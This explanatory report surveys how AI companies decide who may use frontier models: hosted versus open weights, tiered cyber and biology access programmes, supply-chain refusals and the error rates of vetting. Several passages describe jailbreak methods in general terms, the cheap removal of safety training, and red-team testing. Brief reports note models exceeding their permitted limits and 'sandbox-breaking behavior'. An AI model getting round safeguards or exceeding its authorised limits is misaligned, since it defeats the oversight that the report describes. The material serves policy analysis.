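# Who decides access to the most capable AI systems

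## What an access decision is and who can make it

An access decision determines who may use an artificial intelligence (AI) model, for which tasks and on what conditions. Most software is available to anyone who pays for it, but access to the most capable AI models also depends on security, because a system that can find flaws in a bank's software for the bank can also find them for a thief. Companies have therefore stopped offering these models to everyone on the same terms. *Covered Models*, a public list from Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, includes both Claude Fable 5.2, which is generally available to customers, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which only approved partners can use.

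Each such decision raises three questions: who can decide, by what authority, and who can challenge the decision. The third is about accountability, which here means a duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Ability, authority and accountability often don't go together. For example, a company may have the technical means to cut off a customer without owing that customer a reason. A government may have legal authority over a model but no means of its own to switch it off.

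### Hosted models and open weights

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, able to write, program and reason across many subjects, that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Last year's frontier model may no longer be one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Development produces a set of weights, the numerical parameters that let the model turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model.

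A developer can keep the weights on servers it controls and let people use the model remotely, through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), a standard way for programs to communicate. Users of a hosted model like this never have a copy of it. Alternatively, the developer can publish the weights for download, which makes the model open-weight.

Hosting a model and releasing its weights differ most in what the developer can still do afterwards. Toh and Jain (2026) write in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a host can monitor use, slow it down, revoke access, patch the model and retire it. None of these works on a downloaded copy, and the developer can't make the people who hold copies install a fix. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a dangerous model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier for casual misusers,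 but anyone who kept a copy can post it elsewhere. Copies are also cheap to modify. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

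Open weights also protect users from the developer, who cannot change the version they run or end the service. Users can also keep sensitive data on their own machines. But a published model may still be too expensive to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) reports that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, at reduced numerical precision took at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000, not including servers. Renting the hardware from a cloud company is often more practical, but that company can then refuse to serve the user.

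Keeping a model hosted does not keep its abilities scarce for long. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. These scores average many skills, so they are weak evidence about any single dangerous one, but they suggest that refusing access often delays it by months. Hosting also limits access only while the weights stay secret. Anyone who stole them could run the model without its restrictions, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

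### Safeguards, jailbreaks and dual-use skills

Developers surround a hosted model with several kinds of safeguards. Training can make the model refuse certain requests, and filters can check its inputs and outputs. Monitoring follows an account over time and can catch some misuse that shows only across many requests that look harmless one by one. Developers layer these measures so that if one fails, another may still work, an approach engineers call defence-in-depth. A safeguard can also send a request to a different model instead of refusing it. According to AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business), when a user sends Claude Fable 5 a harmful prompt about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

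A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Users may rephrase a forbidden request or break it into steps that each seem innocent. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden tasks, which makes it far more serious than one that extracts a single answer. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts could still bypass safeguards around half of the time. The figure describes the models of 2025, and defences were improving, but it helps explain why developers also consider who is asking, rather than admitting everyone and relying on filters alone.

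The other reason to look at the user is that the request often doesn't reveal their intent. Finding a vulnerability, a weakness that lets an intruder compromise a system, is the same work whether the finder means to repair it or exploit it. Bengio and colleagues report that one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities planted by the organisers in the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. They also describe the same problem in biology, citing a study in which a recent model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, a skill useful both to medical researchers and to someone trying to build a weapon. It is unclear how much this raises the danger, since an attacker would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill.

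Refusing everyone can put defenders at a disadvantage. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on cyber defence, points out that attackers can use open models, steal advanced ones or, if they are states, develop their own, while defenders who respect the refusal go without. It proposes "differential access", which means promoting wide use where the risk is low, managing access more closely as the risk rises, and denying access by default where the risk is highest. Even then, a few selected defenders get access. This assumes that somebody can tell defenders from attackers, which is much harder than defining the levels of access.

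### Structured access

The idea behind most current arrangements is a few years old. In 2019 OpenAI, the US company that later built ChatGPT, at first shared only the smaller versions of its language model GPT-2 because it thought they were less open to misuse. A year later, it kept GPT-3 on its own servers and let approved users reach it through an API. Outside developers also needed approval to build applications on it. OpenAI had commercial motives as well as worries about disinformation.

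*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the practice and gave a theory of it. Structured access means a controlled, arm's-length interaction between a user and an AI system, and it needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from getting around those limits by altering the system or building a copy.

The argument rests on software being both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. It is hard to share "how-to" information for some purposes and not others, because a person can do nothing with it until they have enough, and then they can do everything. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft considered its outputs often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could get no text from it unless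 they found substitute code online, which gave them the whole chatbot. People can also pass information on, and the giver cannot take it back. A tool kept on the owner's premises avoids both problems, because the owner can lend it for one job, watch how the borrower uses it and end the loan.

Later writers drew finer scales. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, cloud or API access, downloadable weights and fully open. IST's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* concluded that the risk of malicious use rises as access becomes more open. That conclusion rests on expert judgement, informed by working groups, interviews and a survey, and not on a count of harms. Toh and Jain distinguish how capable a system may become from who may have a given capability, and they want independent bodies rather than developers to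 define the tiers.

That last proposal answers an objection Shevlane had already recognised, that structured access centralises power in companies with something to sell. Part of his answer was that governments or civil society bodies could set the rules, much as the law bars shops from selling alcohol to children. He also doubted that open release spreads power in the way people hope, because it gives each user a freedom but no say over what the others do. This is a good argument against open release, but it doesn't make a company's control legitimate. Legitimacy depends on the outside rules, which Shevlane offered in 2022 as a possibility.

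### Four decisions that people confuse

News that a company has "restricted" a model can mean several things. Four decisions need separate names because different people may make them for different reasons, and a mistake in each needs a different remedy.

| Decision | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Whether people outside the developer can have the model, and in what form | Which of them may use it |
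| Admission | Whether a particular person or organisation may use the model | What that user may do with it |
| Unlocking | Whether an admitted user gets a capability that safeguards block for others | How long the permission lasts |
| Withdrawal | Whether someone loses a model, an account or a capability they already had | Whether they can get it back |

Release and unlocking are easy to confuse, as the Claude models show. Anthropic says that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and that Fable 5 has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. An organisation that moves from Fable to Mythos therefore gets the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, even though the two look like separate products. A customer can also pass every identity check and be admitted without unlocking anything.

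Withdrawing a model can harm a customer more than never granting access, because the customer may lose a product built on the model rather than just an opportunity. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) treats restricting or removing a released model as a form of incident response, with its own preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. It lists harm to the company among the reasons a developer might hesitate to do this. With open weights, the developer makes only the release decision. Once the file is public, the developer can no longer decide whom to admit, what to unlock or whether to withdraw the model.

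### Where a request can stop

Two other companies often sit between the user and a hosted model. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports, from public documents, that Adobe uses AI models through Google Cloud and that Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent buy them through Microsoft Azure. Suppose an engineer at a water company asks a security product to check some code for flaws. The security firm built the product on Claude Fable 5, which it reaches through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models. The firm is the business customer, AWS is the cloud provider, and Anthropic is the developer.

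The security firm can stop the request before it leaves the product. It can close the engineer's account or instruct the model to answer only certain questions. Its administrators can also block a model, deliberately or by accident. Fable 5, for example, requires the customer to let AWS store prompts and answers and, where necessary, have staff review them. AWS's *Data retention* gives the code for a company-wide rule against human review. That rule makes every model with such a condition unavailable to the whole firm.

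Next, if the customer's settings fall short of what the model requires, AWS's Bedrock service blocks the request and returns an error, so the model never receives the engineer's code. To enforce usage rules, AWS also runs classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, over the traffic. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes them as detecting breaches of both AWS's own rules and the outside developer's acceptable use policy.

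Anthropic keeps some control over its models when customers use them through a cloud provider. It says its policies for these models "follow the model" onto every platform, and its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems apply to all traffic. A large customer that wants AWS to store nothing can ask for an exemption, but for Claude models Anthropic decides who is eligible and may later withdraw the exemption. AWS advises public-sector customers to read the developer's use policy before they build anything, because some prohibitions are absolute and others allow exceptions only with the developer's approval. The terms can also change without the user being consulted. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that prompts and outputs would go to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. AWS now reviews the content itself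 and does not pass it on.

A government can act on any of these companies, and its choice determines how many people lose access. An order to the security firm affects that firm's users. An order to AWS affects everyone who uses the model through AWS, but not people who use it through other clouds. An order to Anthropic can affect every customer on every platform, if Anthropic is subject to that government's law. In each case the company cuts off access, so the US government could order two models cut off in June 2026 without running either. When users run an open-weight model on their own hardware, there is no such company to order. A government can still act on download sites and sellers of computing power, but these may be in another country, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the misuse of open weights a shared international interest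 for much the same reason.

The engineer sees only an answer, a refusal or an error message. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of who can seek redress in AI supply chains, notes that users often have little view of what happens upstream. Firms in the middle are not much better placed. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) examined a firm that must explain its predictions while relying on other companies' models, and found that the explanations can degrade as they pass along the chain. That work concerned predictions, but refusals pass along the same chain. Some causes are easy to report. When a retention setting is the cause, Bedrock can return a message that names the setting. A classifier's verdict or a change in a developer's policy may arrive with less detail. The engineer can complain to the security firm, whose product she uses, but the refusal may have come from a company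 she has no contract with.

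## How AI companies divide access into tiers

Whether a model answers a request depends partly on the access tier of the account that sent it. An access tier is a class of users who receive the same model, capabilities and safeguards on the same conditions. For most frontier models, the lowest tier is open to the public. Above it, Anthropic and OpenAI each run a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users capabilities that the company withholds from everyone else. Both companies have written their most detailed rules for cybersecurity.

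### From a test result to a tier

To set access tiers, a company first tests a model's dangerous skills before release and compares the results with a threshold in its own safety policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. In its April 2025 version, a model counted as High in cybersecurity if it removed bottlenecks to running cyberattacks at scale, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It counted as Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. People at the company have to judge whether the test results fit these definitions, because neither specifies a score.

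AI companies don't have to be certain that a model has critical capabilities before announcing that it might. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By September, Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that Astra had reached that level.

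Anthropic was vaguer when it launched its own restricted models. It wrote in June 2026 that its "Mythos-class" models had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks", but named no level or score in that announcement. The company also decides for itself which later models are similar enough to fall under the same data rules.

AI companies create access tiers when they decide to weaken a model's safeguards for some users. Crossing a threshold means that a model needs safeguards, but it doesn't determine who can use the model. OpenAI rated both GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised version of it, as High, which is below Critical. It released Sol for ordinary use behind filters, but allowed only approved security workers to use the Cyber version, which refused less.

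A company can create tiers of access in two ways. It can keep one model and change the filters around it, as Anthropic does for Fable and Mythos, or it can train a variant that refuses less, as OpenAI does for its Cyber models. Filters are easier to lift for individual customers, but lifting them doesn't change the refusals that come from the model's training.

The company then decides who may apply, how they prove their identity, which uses are permitted, what it records and what gets a user removed. These conditions have to prevent more of the misuse because the model has fewer technical barriers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) justifies these conditions on the grounds that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

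### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's first restricted tier had no public version alongside it. On 7 April 2026, as the software developer Willison (2026) noted on his weblog, the company released Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of partners, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. It wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its skill at finding security flaws to its broader ability with code.

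Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and it committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Entry was by invitation only, according to Anthropic documentation quoted by WaveSpeedAI, an AI vendor. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* describes two months of lobbying for access.

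In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among those with access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it favours organisations that many people depend on, and a small company with equally bad code had no way to get access.

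### One model under two names

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted partners on 9 June. A week earlier, in a post about Glasswing's expansion, it had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for such capabilities to be released generally. At the launch, it said Fable 5's safeguards were ready. The two statements are in some tension, though Anthropic had asked in the earlier post for safeguards that were precise as well as strong, and it conceded that Fable 5's were broader than it would like.

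Anthropic expected Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be similarly well behaved because they share the same underlying model. Both cost $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $50 per million of output, so Mythos customers pay nothing extra for the unlocked capabilities. Fable 5 adds classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. When a classifier detects one, Anthropic switches the user to Opus 4.8 and tells them. Anthropic's early data showed no switch in more than 95% of sessions, and the company considered Fable 5 effectively equal to Mythos 5 in those sessions.

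The biology filter was especially broad, diverting most requests about biology and chemistry, because Anthropic was no longer confident that blocking a narrow set of questions about weapons was enough. On cybersecurity, Anthropic found that its classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive tasks, but those tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. When testers did try to evade them, a public bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief testing window. The safeguards separating the two tiers were therefore strong by the standards of the time, though Anthropic thought that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible.

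Anthropic used the name Mythos 5 for two access tiers, neither of which removed all the safeguards. Glasswing partners received the model with the cyber safeguards off and the biology and chemistry safeguards on. Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers the reverse.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, keep this design, but by then organisations could apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and high-risk cyber tasks such as penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break into a system with its owner's permission. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cyber requests, and the newer Opus 5 answers the biology ones. In early testing,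 Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with a larger fall in cybersecurity than in biology. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones, but this can't be confirmed from the count alone, because a filter can block less by becoming either more accurate or more lenient.

The two versions differ little on ordinary work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks. In a test using 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, and Opus 5.5, from Anthropic's generally available line, rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. Much of the skill that Anthropic restricts is therefore already in its ordinary models, behind filters, which helps explain why its current programme unlocks those models too.

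### Stored prompts as a condition of access

Even the public tier has a data storage condition that some customers find hard to meet. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability, Anthropic made 30 days of storage the default on every platform. Many businesses had previously arranged "zero data retention", under which the provider stores neither their prompts nor the model's answers. Consumer users noticed no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

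Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the stored text lets the company look for misuse across requests, such as an attacker trying hundreds of slight variations of one prompt until one gets through. Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations by default. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires the company to keep it. The company has also promised not to train new models on this data.

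Even a trustworthy bank can therefore lose access to the public model if it has a strict rule against outside storage. Anthropic has since allowed some eligible customers to keep zero retention, and has introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs the automated monitoring on data held in the customer's own systems. This feature was still in private testing in November 2026, and Help Net Security named participants including Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe.

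### The Cyber Verification Program

In October 2026 Anthropic began having most security users apply for access instead of inviting them. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers. All three include Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but they differ in how much Anthropic relaxes the cyber safeguards.

| Tier | Intended users | Work it unlocks | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
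| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, independent researchers | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration-testing firms and in-house teams whose core work is offensive | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, though demand has caused delays |
| Specialized Access | Teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Offensive tests of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 | None |

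Mythos launched with access for about 50 invited organisations. Six months later, an individual bug hunter with a paid plan and a passport could apply to use a Mythos model, although Mythos access now includes less than it did at launch. Users in the Defense tier still encounter blocks on offensive work, and the biology safeguards stay on in every tier. Some uses remain forbidden to everyone, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working) and mass destruction of data.

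Applicants prove who they are and describe their security work. Organisations must also attest to protections on their accounts, such as multi-factor authentication, because anyone who took over an approved account would gain its permissions. The higher tiers require more evidence. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each applicant in depth together with the US government, but existing Glasswing members, whom Anthropic chose privately in the spring, moved into that tier without fresh approval for current models.

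Earlier in October, the same page listed reasons an organisation might be refused access. Anthropic considers whether the work is mainly defensive, whether it can confirm the applicant's identity, and whether someone might divert the capabilities or compel the user to hand them over. It is also more cautious with organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. None of these is a fixed rule, so two organisations that appear similar might receive different decisions.

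Approval covers only work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. A security firm that wants to serve clients needs separate permission for each service. It can apply to run the model itself and hand over finished reports, or to offer a defensive product whose users can't direct the model. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. If the water company's engineer uses a product of that kind, her supplier's membership won't cover her, and her employer would have to apply separately.

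According to Help Net Security, Anthropic also lets customers on its Enterprise plan who are outside the programme use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities. The tool limits the model to one kind of job, so this arrangement is closer to Shevlane's idea of lending a tool for a purpose than an account with fewer filters is.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

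OpenAI offered broader access from the start. It introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a limited set of organisations. On 14 April, a week after Mythos Preview appeared, it announced it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. In *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), Axios contrasted this with the roughly 40 organisations it counted in Anthropic's rollout.

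OpenAI presented the difference as one of principle. It wanted objective criteria and increasingly automated checks, and thought it neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Yet its most permissive model at the time, GPT-5.4-Cyber, went first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. This version of GPT-5.4 refused fewer security requests and could help analyse software without its source code, using the compiled form that customers usually receive. OpenAI also warned that customers who wanted no data stored might face limits, especially if they used its models through another company's platform. In practice, the two companies' policies differed less in their highest access tiers than in their lowest.

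OpenAI's scheme for GPT-5.5 had three levels: the default model with standard safeguards, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work under stronger checks. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the company introduced Daybreak, a broader cyber-defence initiative, in May 2026. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company divided Daybreak access into two tiers that August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general-purpose models without the filters that screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red adds the specially trained Cyber models, for work such as writing exploits and testing whether an attack succeeds.

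OpenAI measured the gap between the tiers with a set of requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or gaining more rights on a computer than an account should have. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Lifting the filters made almost no difference on these requests because Sol's own training made it refuse, and OpenAI had to train a different model to change that. OpenAI wrote the test and filled it with advanced requests, so the result doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defence. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites TechCrunch as reporting that some researchers feel Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, and the test result explains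 that complaint.

A restricted model isn't better at everything. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on OpenAI's test of finding vulnerabilities and writing reports about them. OpenAI attributed the lower score to shorter, less detailed reports. Security teams may therefore want both tiers, and OpenAI recommends that most of them start with Blue.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, sharpened the division because it was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level. The public version helps with defensive tasks but refuses advanced cyber requests, and Campus Technology reported that OpenAI was not making all of the model's cyber capabilities equally accessible. The less restricted version followed on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the limits a researcher sets. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases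 GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* calls it a version of Astra, also rated Critical, that only selected Daybreak Red customers could use at first. OpenAI planned to extend it to all approved Red customers within weeks.

GPT-6 Cyber also has controls that earlier versions lacked. OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do, and it limits requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure. By default, API requests must come from approved networks. Some of these controls guard against the model as well as the user. When OpenAI tested the models without the safety instructions they normally receive, GPT-6 Cyber exceeded its permitted limits in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. International Business Times cautioned that independent verification of the model's results was still limited.

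### Biology tiers and Google's restricted release

For biology, OpenAI has a separate model, GPT-Rosalind. Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which researchers can apply for advanced capabilities in Mythos. Cybersecurity involves a similar choice between a specialised model and the same model with fewer filters.

Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, the frontier model it announced on 30 September 2026. A company may limit a first release because it fears misuse or because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone, so not every restricted release is a security tier. Anthropic considered Fable 5's safeguards ready but lacked computing capacity, so it planned to remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks and charge for it separately until it had enough. Outsiders can tell these motives apart only if the company publishes its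 conditions for access and the reasons for them.

### What the programmes disclose

Both cybersecurity programmes now accept applications, so applicants can compare them. The table uses Anthropic's published rules as of December 2026 and OpenAI's August announcement, with the November additions for GPT-6 Cyber.

| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations for any tier, on an eligible plan; individuals for Defense Access only | Individuals and organisations that do authorised security work |
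| What the company checks | Photo ID or business registration, the applicant's security work and account protections; more evidence for higher tiers | Identity, account security and legal attestations; individual accounts need hardware security keys |
| What approval unlocks | Fewer cyber blocks on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, depending on the tier | Blue: general models without the cyber filters. Red: the specially trained Cyber models |
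| What the company monitors | Prompts and answers, stored by default, with human review of flagged content | Use of the models, with extra cyber monitoring for GPT-6 Cyber; no general storage period in the announcement |
| Who inside the company decides | Not disclosed on the programme page | Not disclosed in the announcement |
| What a refused applicant can do | Apply again after seven days; no appeal described | No appeal described |

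The number of participants is also hard to establish. Glasswing had about 200 member organisations after its June expansion, but Anthropic's programme page gives no total for the tiers that replaced it. For Daybreak, The Vanguard USA reports OpenAI's figure of "thousands" of security professionals, which does not separate Blue from Red. Without those numbers, or the number of applicants turned away, outsiders can't tell how selective either programme is. They also can't use the results to check OpenAI's claim that its criteria are objective.

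Cost can also keep out defenders who would qualify for access. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits, which International Business Times describes as a subsidy for government agencies and essential-service providers with limited resources. Anthropic had already paid for part of its partners' use through Glasswing credits in April. These subsidies give the companies a second way to choose who can use the restricted models, since some approved organisations may not be able to afford much use without them.

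Approved users can still lose access. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw it at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and users can be removed for serving customers without permission. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds the user limit for Red Team or Specialized Access, all its workspaces automatically lose the programme's permissions until it is back within the limit. That organisation can see the cause and fix it, but an applicant refused for a doubtful identity check or a risky customer base has less control, because their only recourse is to wait a week and reapply to the same company.

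## How applicants are vetted and what errors vetting makes

Anthropic and OpenAI reserve their least restricted models for users they trust. They most want to know whether an applicant will misuse the model, but they cannot observe this, so they check things they can observe. "Trusted" can mean that a user has a verified identity, a legitimate purpose, adequate security, an acceptable nationality or a good record. Each of these predicts something different, and an applicant can have one without the others.

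### What "trusted" can mean

A verified identity ties an account to a real person, so the company knows whom to ban or report. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI uses the verification company Persona to check an individual's government ID, along with other signals such as the health of their device. People may behave better after showing a passport, but criminals can also have valid passports.

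A legitimate purpose predicts what the user will do with the model, if the user has described it honestly. Anthropic asks in-house teams applying for Red Team Access, its tier for offensive testing, to confirm that someone with authority over the systems being tested approves each test in advance. This is partly a promise about future tests, so nobody can fully verify it when the team applies.

An applicant's security predicts whether anyone else will use the account after approval. Software usually accesses a model with an API key, which works like a password. Anthropic requires approved organisations to replace these keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it no longer accepts long-lived keys even in its lowest tier. A user with good security may still be dishonest, and many honest researchers have poor security.

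Nationality and location predict which government could prosecute a user or force them to hand over their work, but they are much weaker evidence about the person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a search of 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states. The search found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for misuse. Location is also easy to disguise, and several groups in the same report disguised theirs by routing traffic through rented servers in other countries.

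An applicant's record helps predict their future conduct only if it measures conduct. Anthropic accepts a recent credit in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, as evidence that a testing firm is genuine. But a credit shows skill at finding vulnerabilities, which criminals can have too. One extortionist in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, this person had a better record than many honest researchers.

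### Proportionate access

How much of this evidence a company should demand depends on what the model can do. Toh and Jain call this principle proportionate accessibility, meaning that the more capable, autonomous and potentially harmful a system is, the fewer people should have unconditional access to it. Their Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model applies the principle by sorting AI systems into three tiers, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's tiers sort users.

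| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI for Learning | Education and AI literacy, using deliberately limited systems | Anyone, anonymously if they wish |
| 2. AI for Exploration | Research, development and business use | Mostly registered users, with more checks as capability rises |
| 3. Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable systems and the work with the gravest consequences | Vetted organisations, with logging and the possibility of revocation |

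Toh and Jain assess each system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and demonstrated safety. They assign the system the highest tier that any of the four indicates, so a company can't put a frontier model in Tier 1 by selling it as a tutor.

Toh and Jain also state the principle mathematically. Let X be the breadth of access, from 0 for nobody to 1 for anonymous download by anyone. X must not exceed a limit B, which never rises as capability, autonomy or consequences increase and never falls as demonstrated safety improves. B reaches zero at a ceiling beyond which they think nobody should build or deploy the system. They don't give values for B, so the formula shows which way the limit should move but can't settle a particular case.

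The model is an untested proposal. Toh and Jain acknowledge that it depends on institutions to run it and on a young science of evaluation, and that restricting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands. The model also leaves the hardest part of vetting unsolved, because a rule that admits only legitimate organisations provides no way to recognise them.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, 10,000 people apply to a trusted access programme and 20 of them are malicious. The company's check catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the others. It stops 18 malicious people and admits 2, but it also refuses 499 of the 9,980 legitimate applicants. About 97% of the 517 people refused are legitimate.

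This happens even though the check is right about 95% of the time, because legitimate applicants outnumber malicious ones by about 500 to one. Even a small error rate among legitimate applicants produces far more refusals than there are malicious applicants. The next table changes one or two of the invented numbers at a time.

| Invented case | Malicious applicants | Malicious caught | Legitimate refused | Malicious people admitted | Legitimate people refused | Legitimate share of refusals |
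|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original check | 20 | 90% | 5% | 2 | 499 | 97% |
| Stricter check | 20 | 95% | 15% | 1 | 1,497 | 99% |
| More precise check | 20 | 90% | 1% | 2 | 100 | 85% |
| More attackers apply | 200 | 90% | 5% | 20 | 490 | 73% |

The stricter check keeps out one more malicious applicant but turns away another 998 legitimate ones. That is worthwhile only if admitting one malicious user does more harm than 998 wrongful refusals, which is probably not the case for a model that explains known flaws but might be for one that can carry out an attack. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* describes a demonstration in which OpenAI's public model refused to write an exploit for a known vulnerability, the middle tier wrote one, and GPT-5.5-Cyber used it to take over a test server. A mistaken admission does more harm at each higher tier, which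 is the best argument for proportionate access.

A more precise check would be better than a stricter one, since it spares 399 legitimate applicants from rejection without admitting anyone dangerous. But it requires better evidence, which takes time to collect and which some honest applicants don't have.

The results also depend on how many attackers apply, which can't be determined from public data. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026, but those accounts weren't a sample of applicants to a vetted programme.

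Letting people reapply, as Anthropic does after seven days, also changes the number of errors. If the second review were independent of the first, wrongful refusals in the original example would fall from 499 to about 25, while the number of malicious people admitted would rise from 2 to about 4. Real reviews aren't independent, because an applicant who lacks an accepted certificate will probably still lack it a week later. Reapplying helps most when the first refusal had a temporary cause, such as a badly lit photograph.

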